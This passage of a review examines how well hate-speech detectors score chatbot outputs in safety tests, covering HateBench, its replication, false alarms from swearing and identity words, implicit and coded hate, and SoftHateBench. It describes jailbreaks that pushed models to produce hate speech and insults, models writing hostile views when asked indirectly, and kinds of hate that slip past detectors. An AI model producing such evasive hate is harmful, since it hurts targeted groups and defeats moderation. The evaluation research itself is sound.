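One difference is that GPT-4's prose was harder to read than GPT-3.5's by three measures. The Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, was 12.4 for GPT-4 and 10.0 for GPT-3.5. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 46.8 for GPT-4 and 37.5 for GPT-3.5. The ratio of distinct words to all words was 0.123 compared with 0.100.

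Their other explanation is swearing. GPT-4 used profanity in 53 per cent of its harmless outputs, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-3.5. One GPT-4 output used an expletive in almost every clause to praise women's ability to multitask. Human labellers called it harmless, but OpenAI's detector flagged it. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.815 for GPT-3.5 to 0.463 for GPT-4.

Swearing explains the results much better than difficult prose does. If GPT-4's prose were too difficult for the detectors, they should also have missed more of its hate, but Perspective did not. Its specificity of 0.463 and F1 of 0.621 imply a recall of about 0.98, so it missed around 6 of GPT-4's 321 hateful texts. It also flagged about 390 of the 726 harmless ones, which means more than half of its flags were wrong.

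Perspective identified nearly all of the hate speech from more capable models, which contradicts Shen and colleagues' statement in the paper's discussion that detectors are probably unable to do so. However, Perspective could not tell hate speech apart from friendly text full of swearwords.

The swearing may also be due more to the jailbreaks than to GPT-4, since both jailbreaks told the model to swear constantly. GPT-4 seems to have followed that instruction more readily than the requests for hate, since it wrote less than a third as many hateful texts as GPT-3.5. A jailbreak without the instruction might have produced a much smaller drop. TweetHate's F1 hardly changed between the two models, so the problem does not affect every detector.

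### Human comments and identity groups

For comparison, Shen and colleagues scored 39,565 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. All eight detectors did worse on these than on the full model-written set, although most of them had been trained on comments written by people.

The researchers looked for the cause by plotting samples of both kinds of text by their features. The human comments were more scattered and overlapped with the models' outputs, while GPT-4's outputs lay furthest from the human ones. The overlap may explain why the detectors work on model-written text at all, but not why they work better on it than on human comments.

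A more likely reason is that HateBench contains many easy cases. A model asked for something toxic or something positive will usually write an obvious example, whereas people online are often sarcastic or reply to something the detector can't see. Different kinds of raters also labelled the two sets of text, with more than 11,000 crowd workers rating the human comments and three specialists labelling the model outputs. The higher scores on model-written text are therefore weak evidence that detectors work better on text from chatbots than on text from people.

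Published results on human text can also be too high when a detector has trained on the test data. Detoxify Original scored 0.905 on one part of the Wikipedia comments it was built from, but 0.737 on the part reserved for testing. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.999 on HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, and Shen and colleagues suspect it had trained on some of them. HateBench's results are more trustworthy in this respect because the outputs it used were new.

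Accuracy also depends on which group a text is about. On model-written text, Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for outputs about gay people to 0.933 for outputs about Christians. That 27-point gap is too large to be chance, though a gap of a few points could be, since each group has only about 230 outputs.

These differences don't carry over from human text to model-written text, as Perspective's F1 for sexual orientation shows.

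| Group | Human comments | Model-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
| Lesbians | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Heterosexual people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

Among human comments, Perspective did worst on those about heterosexual people, but among model-written texts it did best on those about the same group. So a safety study that compares how often a model attacks different groups can't use error rates from social media to correct its results.

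### What the 2026 replication found

Becker and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam reran the detectors on HateBench's original outputs and then ran them on a new set of their own. They also added OpenAI's newer moderation model, omni-moderation.

The original paper averages F1 over the two classes, while the replication reports it only for the hateful class, which makes the results look less alike than they are. LFTW, for example, has the same precision and recall in both papers, but an F1 of 0.825 in the original and 0.818 in the replication. The table below gives F1 for the hateful class throughout, with the original values recalculated from precision and recall.

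| Detector | Original outputs, HateBench | Original outputs, replication | New outputs, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI moderation (older model) | 0.849 | 0.838 | – |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | – | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| LFTW | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| Perspective | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| HSBERT | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| Detoxify Original | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.809 |
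| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| Detoxify Unbiased | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.814 |

Becker and colleagues had to rewrite much of the code, and they chose new thresholds that maximized each detector's F1. Even so, the scores of six of the eight detectors on the original outputs changed by less than 0.02, so HateBench's overall results replicate well.

Detoxify Unbiased improved the most, which Becker and colleagues attribute to an updated model. The new threshold is unlikely to be the whole cause, because the detector caught about 570 more hateful texts with only about 20 more false alarms. A lower threshold would normally flag far more harmless texts. Detoxify also returns several scores, and the two teams may have used different ones.

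Becker and colleagues report that every detector improved on text from GPT-3.5, with Perspective's F1 score rising from 0.878 to 0.933. But the original score is also about 0.93 if F1 covers only the hateful class, so Perspective had not improved. Its score on text from GPT-4 was about 0.61 in both studies.

The change of metric can't explain Perspective's drop on Baichuan2 from 0.855 to 0.709. If the hateful class had an F1 of 0.709 in the original, the harmless class would have needed an F1 above the maximum of 1 to bring the average to 0.855. Since Perspective's overall result on the same outputs barely changed, a mistake in the replication's figures for Baichuan2 seems more likely than a real decline.

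### Three OpenAI models that wrote no hate speech

For their new set, Becker and colleagues sent the same requests, with the same two jailbreaks, to the original six models and three others: GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS-20b and Mistral-7B-Instruct. This gave 16,524 outputs, or 1,836 per model. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, labelled the outputs and agreed with a human reader on 88 per cent of a sample of 900.

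| Model | Hateful, HateBench | Hateful, replication | Refusals, HateBench | Refusals, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 335 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 789 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 693 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 339 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 319 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 703 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 1,253 | – | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | – | 0 | – | 1,520 |
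| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 | – | 1,521 |

According to these labels, GPT-4, GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful text. GPT-5-nano gave 315 harmless answers, close to the 306 neutral or positive requests it received without a jailbreak, so it probably refused nearly everything else.

This is good news about two jailbreaks that had been public for some time, but it doesn't show that the models resist other attacks. Becker and colleagues conclude only that the jailbreaks "appear to be fixed" for GPT-4.

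Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 1,253 hateful texts and refused six requests. Only 918 of the 1,836 requests were negative, so at least 335 of the hateful texts must have come from neutral or positive requests. The obvious cause is the jailbreaks, which also told the model to insult the user, although some of these texts may have been wrongly labeled hateful.

The rise among the older open models is suspicious because OPT's weights had not changed since HateBench, yet its count of hateful texts more than doubled and its refusals almost disappeared. Labelling probably accounts for much of this. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from the human reader's on 36 of 100 OPT outputs, mostly because it labelled harmless text as hateful. It may also have counted rambling non-answers as answers, whereas HateBench's labellers had set them aside.

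Omni-moderation had the highest F1 on the new outputs, at 0.891. Becker and colleagues caution that OpenAI made both this detector and the model that supplied the labels, so the two may make the same errors.

They also conclude that detectors still do significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5". This is true of GPT-4's original outputs, but it can't be tested on GPT-5-nano, which wrote no hate speech. All the hateful text in both studies comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, and how well detectors recognise hate from the strongest current models is still unknown.

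### Are jailbroken outputs harder to classify?

Shen and colleagues found that detectors did about as well on jailbroken outputs as on plain ones, or slightly better. The macro-averaged F1 of OpenAI's moderation model was 0.798 on plain outputs and 0.814 on jailbroken ones. The researchers suggest that jailbroken models write more openly toxic text, which is easier to recognise.

Becker and colleagues write that performance "consistently drops" on jailbroken outputs, with a difference of at least 0.1 for every detector. But in the same passage they also write that BERT-HateXplain scored below 0.5 on plain outputs and that HSBERT no longer did better on plain outputs than on jailbroken ones, which both count against this claim.

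BERT-HateXplain's overall F1 was about 0.72. When a set of texts is split in two, the overall F1 for the hateful class always lies between the F1 values of the parts. So if BERT-HateXplain scored below 0.5 on plain outputs, it must have scored above 0.72 on jailbroken ones. F1 went up for at least this detector, and the sentence about a drop is probably a mistake.

A higher F1 doesn't mean the detector worked better, though. In the replication's new set, 734 of 4,369 plain outputs (16.8 per cent) were hateful, compared with 4,320 of 6,584 jailbroken outputs (65.6 per cent). That difference alone is enough to change F1 substantially.

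Let π be the prevalence of hateful texts, r the recall and s the specificity. The F1 for the hateful class is then

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

Recall and specificity describe how the detector treats hateful and non-hateful text, while the prevalence π depends only on how much of the text is hateful. The table varies only π and keeps recall at 0.87 and specificity at 0.78, Perspective's values in HateBench.

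| Per 1,000 outputs | Plain (16.8% hateful) | Jailbroken (65.6% hateful) |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts flagged | 146 | 571 |
| Hateful texts missed | 22 | 85 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 183 | 76 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| F1, hateful class | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| F1, macro-averaged | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The same detector, with the same error rates, has an F1 of 0.59 when hateful texts are rare and 0.88 when they are more common, mainly because rarity lowers precision. Macro-averaging reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

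The share of hateful text also affects HateBench's own comparison of plain and jailbroken outputs. About 14 per cent of the plain outputs and 61 per cent of the jailbroken ones were hateful. If OpenAI's moderation model had kept its overall recall and specificity in both conditions, its macro-averaged F1 would have been about 0.74 on plain outputs and 0.86 on jailbroken ones. The observed values were 0.80 and 0.81, so the detector did better than expected on plain outputs and worse on jailbroken ones.

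So jailbroken outputs are probably harder to classify, at least with these two jailbreaks and this detector. Harmless text full of swearwords would produce this pattern. A firmer answer would need recall and specificity for each condition, which would show whether the detector's accuracy or the mix of hateful and harmless text had changed.

Prevalence also affects comparisons between models. In HateBench, after refusals were removed, 72 per cent of GPT-3.5's outputs were hateful, but only 31 per cent of GPT-4's. If recall and specificity had stayed the same, this difference alone would have lowered Perspective's macro-averaged F1 from 0.88 on GPT-3.5's text to about 0.84 on GPT-4's. It actually fell to 0.62, mostly because of a higher false-alarm rate.

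### False alarms from swearing and identity words

Swearwords are more common in abusive online comments than in friendly ones, so a detector trained on such comments can treat a swearword itself as a sign of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that the tool scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

Mistaking swearing for hate speech is a particular problem in adversarial tests, because many jailbreaks ask the model to be crude as well as harmful. A model may write in the crude style without attacking anyone. Becker and colleagues noticed swearing in jailbroken outputs that were not hateful. If a detector flags such outputs, the study counts the jailbreak as successful even though it produced only bad language.

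Identity words cause similar errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe an early evaluation in which Jigsaw found that Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic only because it named an identity. Jigsaw published the result and ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias.

The competition did not solve the problem for model-written text. Detoxify Unbiased was trained on the competition's data, but it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the harmless outputs in HateBench, about the same share as Detoxify Original. HateBench is a hard test for a detector that reacts to group names, because every output in it answers a request about an identity group. It is also realistic, since researchers who test for hate speech usually ask about such groups.

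Becker and colleagues report that, in an extreme case, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts as hateful for the group "gay" and wrongly flagged 508. In one of the wrongly flagged texts, the writer called gay people awesome and said they were glad to be gay. The researchers think the detectors may react to the word "gay" because people have long used it as an insult online.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the numbers can't be right as described. They add up to 595 flags, but there are only 536 outputs about gay people, 222 in HateBench and 314 in the new set. The count must include other texts, or include some texts more than once. Becker and colleagues also found that the problem disappeared when they used the original study's results, and they attribute it to their own choice of thresholds. So 508 is not a reliable estimate of how often Perspective makes this mistake.

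### Counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and dialect

Counterspeech is text that answers or rejects hate. It often has to mention the prejudice it argues against, so it shares much of its vocabulary with hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective labelled counterspeech as hateful.

Chat models often answer hostile requests with counterspeech. In HateBench, Vicuna wrote that some people have negative beliefs about Muslims, but that Muslims are a diverse group who deserve respect like everyone else. The labellers marked this as harmless. If a detector flagged it, the model would get a worse score for a response that many developers would want.

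Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. Studies that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective too often flags reclaimed slurs and other content by or about LGBTQ people. The detector receives a text without information about its author or audience, so it cannot tell a reclaimed slur from an attack.

Even a human reader may be unsure whether text written by a language model is hateful. A model belongs to no group, so it can't reclaim a slur on its own behalf, but it can write dialogue for a character who does. Whether that dialogue counts as hateful depends on the request and the story, and most scoring procedures don't include either in the detector's input.

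Perspective also flags African-American English too often, and Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers have found the same bias in academic detectors. This bias would affect a safety study if, for example, a tester asked a model to reply in that dialect. The model's harmless replies would then score higher than the same content in standard English, and researchers might mistake the detector's bias for a difference in the model's behaviour.

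Outside researchers can measure the bias but can't trace its cause, because Jigsaw has not documented who the raters were. The raters may have misread the dialect, their instructions may have been poor, or the training comments may have contained too little harmless text in that dialect.

### False alarms on refusals

A refusal can trigger a detector if it repeats the request. For example, a model that replies that it won't write a statement calling some group inferior has put the group's name next to a demeaning word. OpenAI's warning about its own moderation model covers this case.

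HateBench and its replication don't estimate how often detectors wrongly flag refusals as hateful, because both teams removed refusals before running the detectors. This estimate matters more as models become safer. In the replication, GPT-5-nano refused 1,521 of its 1,836 requests. If a detector wrongly flagged 2 per cent of those refusals, a rate invented for illustration, it would report about 30 hateful outputs even if the model had written none.

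Short refusals that only apologise are unlikely to be wrongly flagged as hate speech. The risk is higher for long refusals that explain what is wrong with the request and for those that offer to discuss prejudice instead. Researchers who keep refusals in their data could check for this error with little effort by scoring a few hundred of them separately.

### German text

Perspective covers 18 languages, but its scores are not comparable across them. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective rates German as more toxic than other languages. They started with about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries.

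That difference alone could mean that German speakers are ruder on Twitter. To rule this out, the researchers machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for their English translations.

Machine translation might soften insults, which would also lower the scores. Nogara and colleagues therefore also compared Italian tweets with their translations. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the German originals scored 0.085 higher than their translations at the median, while the Italian originals scored 0.006 lower. Since the Italian tweets show no similar gap, translation can't easily explain the German one.

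All of these medians are far below the usual thresholds, so a typical German tweet would still pass as harmless. But the bias affects texts nearer the thresholds. On average, a platform that used Perspective to remove toxic posts would remove about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

The researchers could not find the cause. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained it. German tweets without umlauts had almost the same scores, and Swedish tweets, which also use such letters, had normal ones. The researchers did find that ten exact scores accounted for more than 10 per cent of the German tweets from their first collection, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. This looks like a fault in the model rather than a response to what people wrote.

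These scores date from 2022 and 2023, and Jigsaw may have changed the classifier since. Nogara and colleagues studied tweets, not chatbot outputs. Still, the fault does not seem to depend on the topic or on who wrote the text, so it would probably affect scores for a chatbot's German too. A developer who tested the same chatbot in German and English could easily mistake the fault for safety training that works less well in German.

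Perspective can also score abusive text too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model tested in Hindi could therefore appear safer than it is.

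## Why do detectors miss subtle and coded hate speech?

A detector that flags friendly swearing can also pass a hostile text that contains no swearing. Researchers call such text implicit hate. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines it as coded or indirect language that disparages people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or gender. Detectors miss much more of it than of open abuse. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perspective missed 14 per cent of openly offensive tweets and 73 per cent of implicitly hateful ones.

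### Six kinds of missed hate

The examples below are about an invented group, the valley people, and are much milder than real hate speech.

| Kind | How it works | Mild example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype stated as fact | Presents a prejudice as common knowledge | "Valley people have never been good with money." |
| Insinuation | Hints at an accusation without making it | "Funny how things go missing when valley people visit." |
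| Irony | Says the opposite of what the writer means | "Another valley family. Just what the school needed." |
| Dehumanising comparison | Likens people to animals, disease or dirt | "They are spreading through the town like damp." |
| Coded term (dog whistle) | Uses a word with an innocent public meaning and a hostile one for insiders | "Our low-altitude friends are back." |
| Hostile argument in polite language | Combines a shared value with a claim about the group and leaves the conclusion to the reader | "A town must keep its streets safe. Thefts have risen since the valley people came." |

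A single text can use several of these. ElSherief and colleagues used a slightly different list to sort 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets from American hate groups and their followers. About 35 per cent complained that white people were the real victims of racism, 28 per cent celebrated hate groups or their ideologies, and 25 per cent spread stereotypes or misinformation. Claims of inferiority, including dehumanising comparisons, made up 6 per cent and irony 3 per cent. The tweets date from 2015 to 2017, and a chatbot's implicit hate may have a different mix.

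The polite argument is the hardest kind to classify, even for people. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) call it "soft hate" in *SoftHateBench* and treat it separately because it usually breaks no platform rule. People can also cite crime figures in good faith, and the text alone may not show whether they did. A detector that flagged every such argument would flag much legitimate political debate. Some of the misses reported below therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as hate speech.

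### Training data full of open abuse

Many researchers collected hate speech by searching for posts that contained slurs or offensive words. This finds hateful posts quickly, but most of them are crude. ElSherief and colleagues found swearwords in 70 and 74 per cent of the hateful posts in two Twitter collections from 2017 and 2018, and in 28 per cent of those in a random sample from Gab, a social network. In their own collection, which they designed to capture implicit hate, the share was 3 per cent. A detector trained on the cruder collections has fewer examples of hate without swearing to learn from.

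Detectors may also miss subtle hate speech because of how researchers combine raters' labels. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, argue that merging the votes of many raters favours the majority's view. If only a few raters recognise a stereotype, the text gets a low toxicity label and the detector learns to pass it. The argument is plausible, but Piedras et al. did not test it. They suggest having randomly chosen raters judge their examples to see whether most would call them harmless.

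Better labels are also hard to get. ElSherief and colleagues had three crowd workers label each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and all three agreed on only 46 per cent of the tweets. The majority vote produced 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets. Trained research assistants then reviewed these and rejected 756, or 15 per cent, as not hateful. A detector trained on the crowd workers' labels would have learned from those mistakes.

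### Reliance on individual words

Shen and colleagues tested which words most affect the scores from Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and TweetHate. They took 1,000 outputs from HateBench, replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the score changed. They left out words that appeared fewer than 20 times.

The word "gay" had the most influence on all three detectors. Six of the 15 most influential words for Perspective referred to identity groups, as did ten of the 15 for OpenAI's model. Perspective's list also included derogatory words such as "inferior", "burden" and "weak". A detector that relies on such words has little to go on when an insinuation names no group and uses no derogatory word.

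These word rankings are only moderate evidence that detectors rely on surface words. HateBench's requests were all about identity groups, so group names were bound to rank high. A word such as "inferior" may also rank high because the sentence's meaning depends on it. Swearwords cause many false alarms but are missing from the lists, probably because a text full of swearing still contains plenty of it after one word is removed.

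### Missing context

Detectors usually score a text on its own, so they can miss hostility that depends on what came before it. For example, the comment "They always do this" is harmless under a video of kittens but hostile under a news report about a minority.

In a safety study, the missing context is often the prompt. Suppose a tester asks a model about valley people and it replies, "I would keep my children away from them." The reply names no group, so a detector that scores it alone cannot detect that "them" refers to one. Scoring the prompt and reply together would supply the context but bring back the problem that Gehman and colleagues avoided by scoring continuations separately.

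Perspective may not process the whole reply. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words, a limit its documentation did not mention. With that limit, a hostile conclusion three paragraphs after a chatbot's balanced introduction would not affect the score.

### Missing background knowledge and new code words

A detector may miss a reference to a stereotype it has not learned. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective systematically missed implicit hate that depends on background knowledge, and another study in which Perspective recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level.

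Su and colleagues gave three small language models the polite arguments from their benchmark, along with the unstated conclusion that readers are meant to draw. In the example about thefts, this would be a sentence such as "Valley people harm the town." On the hardest texts, the detection rate of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 23 to 92 per cent.

The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to draw the inference themselves. That may be right, though the added sentence is itself openly hostile, so a model could flag it without understanding the argument before it. Adding the same sentence to harmless texts would help separate these explanations, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

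People who use coded terms have a reason to invent new ones once moderators learn the old ones. A detector has no examples of a term coined after its training data was collected. Hartmann and colleagues consider the way slurs and coded language change a good reason for Jigsaw to have retrained Perspective. Many free detectors are files that researchers download once and may use for years without updating them.

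Even if a detector learns a coded term, always flagging it will produce false alarms, because most people who use the word may mean nothing hateful by it. To tell the two uses apart, the detector would need context it usually lacks.

### SASS, a test written to defeat Perspective

Researchers study implicit hate less than its importance warrants. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 detection studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 17 of the studies (30.4 per cent) fully addressed implicit hate. This figure doesn't measure how many hateful texts the detectors missed.

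Perspective missed nearly all the toxic texts in SASS, a 2023 benchmark of 250 short texts that Piedras and colleagues wrote to expose Perspective's weaknesses. Eight of the benchmark's ten categories contain subtle forms of toxicity, such as sarcasm, stereotyping and blackmail. The other two contain neutral sentences and friendly ones that might trigger a false alarm. The researchers rated the texts themselves and judged about 181 toxic. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught about nine of these, a recall of 0.05.

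That number greatly exaggerates the problem. In each toxic category, the researchers chose 15 of the 25 texts because Perspective had already missed them, scoring them below 0.5. They wrote the other ten without checking the score. The reported figures imply that between 61 and 80 of the toxic texts came from this unchecked group, which would put Perspective's recall on them at 11 to 15 per cent. That recall is still poor, but the researchers wrote these texts after learning from the first batch what Perspective tends to miss.

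Many SASS texts aren't hate speech, since blackmail and manipulation need not involve a group. The researchers also ran Perspective on 1,000 tweets from an existing hate-speech test, where its F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.08 on SASS. The SASS result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that people could easily write toxic texts that Perspective missed at the time, but it doesn't measure how often a language model writes them.

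### The Implicit Hate Corpus, ToxiGen and HateCheck

The Implicit Hate Corpus, also called Latent Hatred, is a more natural test because people wrote its texts for their own purposes. ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups and selected those with words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets that an older classifier flagged as offensive or that contained a known slur or swearword, so the corpus leaves out much of the hate that a simple word filter would catch. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the remaining tweets.

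ToxiGen, the machine-written collection from 2022, is closer to the situation in a safety study. According to *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024), it contains 274,186 statements by GPT-3 about 13 minorities, about half of them toxic and the rest benign.

The table gives the share of toxic texts that two detectors missed in Wen and colleagues' 2023 tests.

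| Collection | Perspective | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tweets | 14% | 73% |
| ToxiGen | 72% | 68% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 73% | 75% |

Perspective missed five times as many texts when they contained no open abuse. OpenAI's model missed about as many openly offensive tweets as implicitly hateful ones, probably because many of the offensive tweets don't insult anyone on the basis of identity. Not flagging those tweets may be correct under OpenAI's definition of hate. The model's misses on the other two collections are harder to justify, though OpenAI has since released a newer model.

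The language model tested as a judge missed only about one in ten texts in the two collections of implicit hate speech. But these miss rates don't account for false alarms, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging every text.

HateCheck, from 2021, consists of 3,728 short cases that test 29 abilities. The cases are much clearer than most real posts, and recent language models classify them accurately. Su and colleagues report accuracies of 93 to 95 per cent for three models. A high score on HateCheck is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect subtle hate.

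### SoftHateBench

Su and colleagues built SoftHateBench to test detectors on hostile arguments in polite language. They started with 4,745 hateful posts from earlier collections and had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 identify the view each post expressed. The model then wrote three softer texts for each post: a polite argument that names the group, a version that replaces the name with a coded reference, and a casual post that hides its hostility behind disclaimers and hints.

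The table shows the percentage of texts that each of seven systems flagged, out of the twelve tested. HateBERT and HateRoBERTa are traditional detectors. The next three are small language models trained for moderation, and the last two are general-purpose models instructed to act as moderators.

| System | Original post | Polite argument | Coded group name | Veiled post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT (IMSyPP version) | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
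| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

HateRoBERTa comes from the same project as LFTW and is probably the same detector. LFTW caught 84.5 per cent of hateful texts in HateBench, but HateRoBERTa caught only 12.3 per cent of the polite arguments here. Su and colleagues did not test Perspective or OpenAI's moderation model.

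Detectors score lower on the softer texts than on the original posts partly because of how the researchers chose the texts. They kept an original post only if most of a panel of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were later part of the test, which raises the scores on the original posts. They used two other classifiers to screen out softer texts in which the hate was too obvious, which probably lowers the scores on the rest.

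Human readers also had trouble with some of these texts. In a sample of 500 from each group, three annotators confirmed hostility in 85 per cent of the polite arguments, 76 per cent of the coded texts and 64 per cent of the veiled posts. A detector that agreed perfectly with them would therefore flag only 64 per cent of the veiled posts. The average system flagged 21.2 per cent, so it missed about two-thirds of the posts that the annotators would confirm, even if every flag fell on such a post.

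Some targets in the benchmark also fall outside common definitions of hate speech. OpenAI's definition, for example, doesn't list political ideologies or social elites. GPT-5-mini flagged 20 per cent of the polite arguments against elites and 85 per cent of those against gay and lesbian people. The lower figure may reflect a narrower idea of hate speech as much as a failure to detect it.

The main results include no harmless texts, so we can't tell from them whether Gemma3-4B is good at recognising soft hate or just flags a lot of text. In a separate test, Su and colleagues added harmless arguments in the same style. The table gives the accuracy of three language models on that set and two older ones.

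| Language model | HateCheck | Implicit Hate Corpus | SoftHateBench with harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.8% | 76.6% | 55.1% |

The scores on the Implicit Hate Corpus are less impressive than they look, because about 62 per cent of its tweets are not hateful, according to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025). A program that flagged nothing would therefore be 62 per cent accurate on the full collection. On SoftHateBench, human annotators agreed with the intended labels for 85.7 per cent of a sample with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. GPT-OSS-20B scored barely above 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give if the models faced the same balance.

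### How well do these tests cover dog whistles?

SoftHateBench's coded texts offer some evidence about dog whistles. Replacing the group's name lowered the average detection rate from 43.5 to 32.9 per cent. But people could also identify the target less often, in 75.6 per cent of the coded versions compared with 99.8 per cent of the polite arguments, so part of the drop may come from texts that had become too vague to identify anyone.

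Qwen3Guard-4B did much better on the coded texts than on the originals. Su and colleagues think it is more sensitive to coded references. It might also tend to flag vague references to groups in general, even harmless ones, and only a test with harmless examples could rule that out.

These coded references also differ from real dog whistles. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated them, and the researchers chose versions whose meaning could still be inferred from the original text. A real dog whistle may depend entirely on knowledge that insiders share. Detectors would probably do worse on a new dog whistle than on these coded references, but SoftHateBench doesn't test this.

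### Did subtler prompts defeat the detectors in HateBench?

Shen and colleagues found less reason for concern when they tried to get subtler hate from GPT-3.5. One set of prompts asked for text that hate-speech detectors would miss, and the other had the model play a prejudiced character. The researchers labelled a random sample of 100 outputs. They report only rates, which imply that the sample contained 22 hateful texts from the first set and 30 from the second. The table shows how many of them each detector caught.

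| Detector | Asked to avoid detection (22 hateful texts) | Prejudiced character (30 hateful texts) |
|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 21 | 30 |
| OpenAI moderation | 20 | 30 |
| LFTW | 17 | 30 |
| Perspective | 14 | 25 |
| Detoxify Original | 12 | 25 |

TweetHate and OpenAI's model, the two strongest detectors in the main test, missed almost nothing. Perspective's recall was 0.64 on the first set, compared with about 0.94 implied by its main-test results for GPT-3.5. With only 22 texts, the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.80, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain.

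The result is a useful counterweight to SoftHateBench because the texts came from simple requests to a chatbot and were not selected for being hard to detect. But it covers only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, which may not have been good at avoiding detection even when asked to. OpenAI's moderation model missed far more of the hate groups' tweets in the test described above, possibly because GPT-3.5's texts were less subtle.

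### Would a safety-trained model write this kind of hate?

When an adversarial prompt pushes a safety-trained model to answer, the model might express the requested prejudice in its usual polite style. If so, detectors would be weakest on the models that developers had trained most carefully.

Wen and colleagues found that language models can write varied toxic text without open insults, and that widely used detectors miss most of it. In Su and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused most direct requests for hateful text but expressed the same views much more often when asked indirectly. When used as a detector, it flagged only 36 per cent of the polite arguments and 25 per cent of the veiled posts it had written. A model is less likely to refuse to write a hateful text if it doesn't recognise the text as hateful.

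Evidence that this happens often in adversarial tests is much weaker. HateBench's jailbreaks asked for swearing, so their openly abusive outputs don't settle how often it happens. The replication by Becker and colleagues doesn't settle it either. Three OpenAI models wrote no text labelled as hateful, but the labels came from GPT-5-mini, which missed half of SoftHateBench's veiled posts.

None of these studies measured how often a current model under attack produces implicit rather than open hate. To find out, people would have to read a random sample of its outputs, including those the detector passed, because checking only the flagged outputs would reveal false alarms but no misses.

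## Do scores stay comparable across thresholds, tool versions and time?

Each error rate reported so far applies to one version of a detector at one threshold. Anyone who compares a new model's toxicity with a figure from an older paper assumes that neither the detector nor the threshold has changed enough to matter. This assumption often fails for Perspective. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts after more than two years, and the number labelled toxic fell by almost half.

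### What does a score of 0.7 mean?

Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, describes the score as the probability that a reader will find a text toxic. Gehman and colleagues read it the same way because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. But Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated and say they match no real-world quantity.

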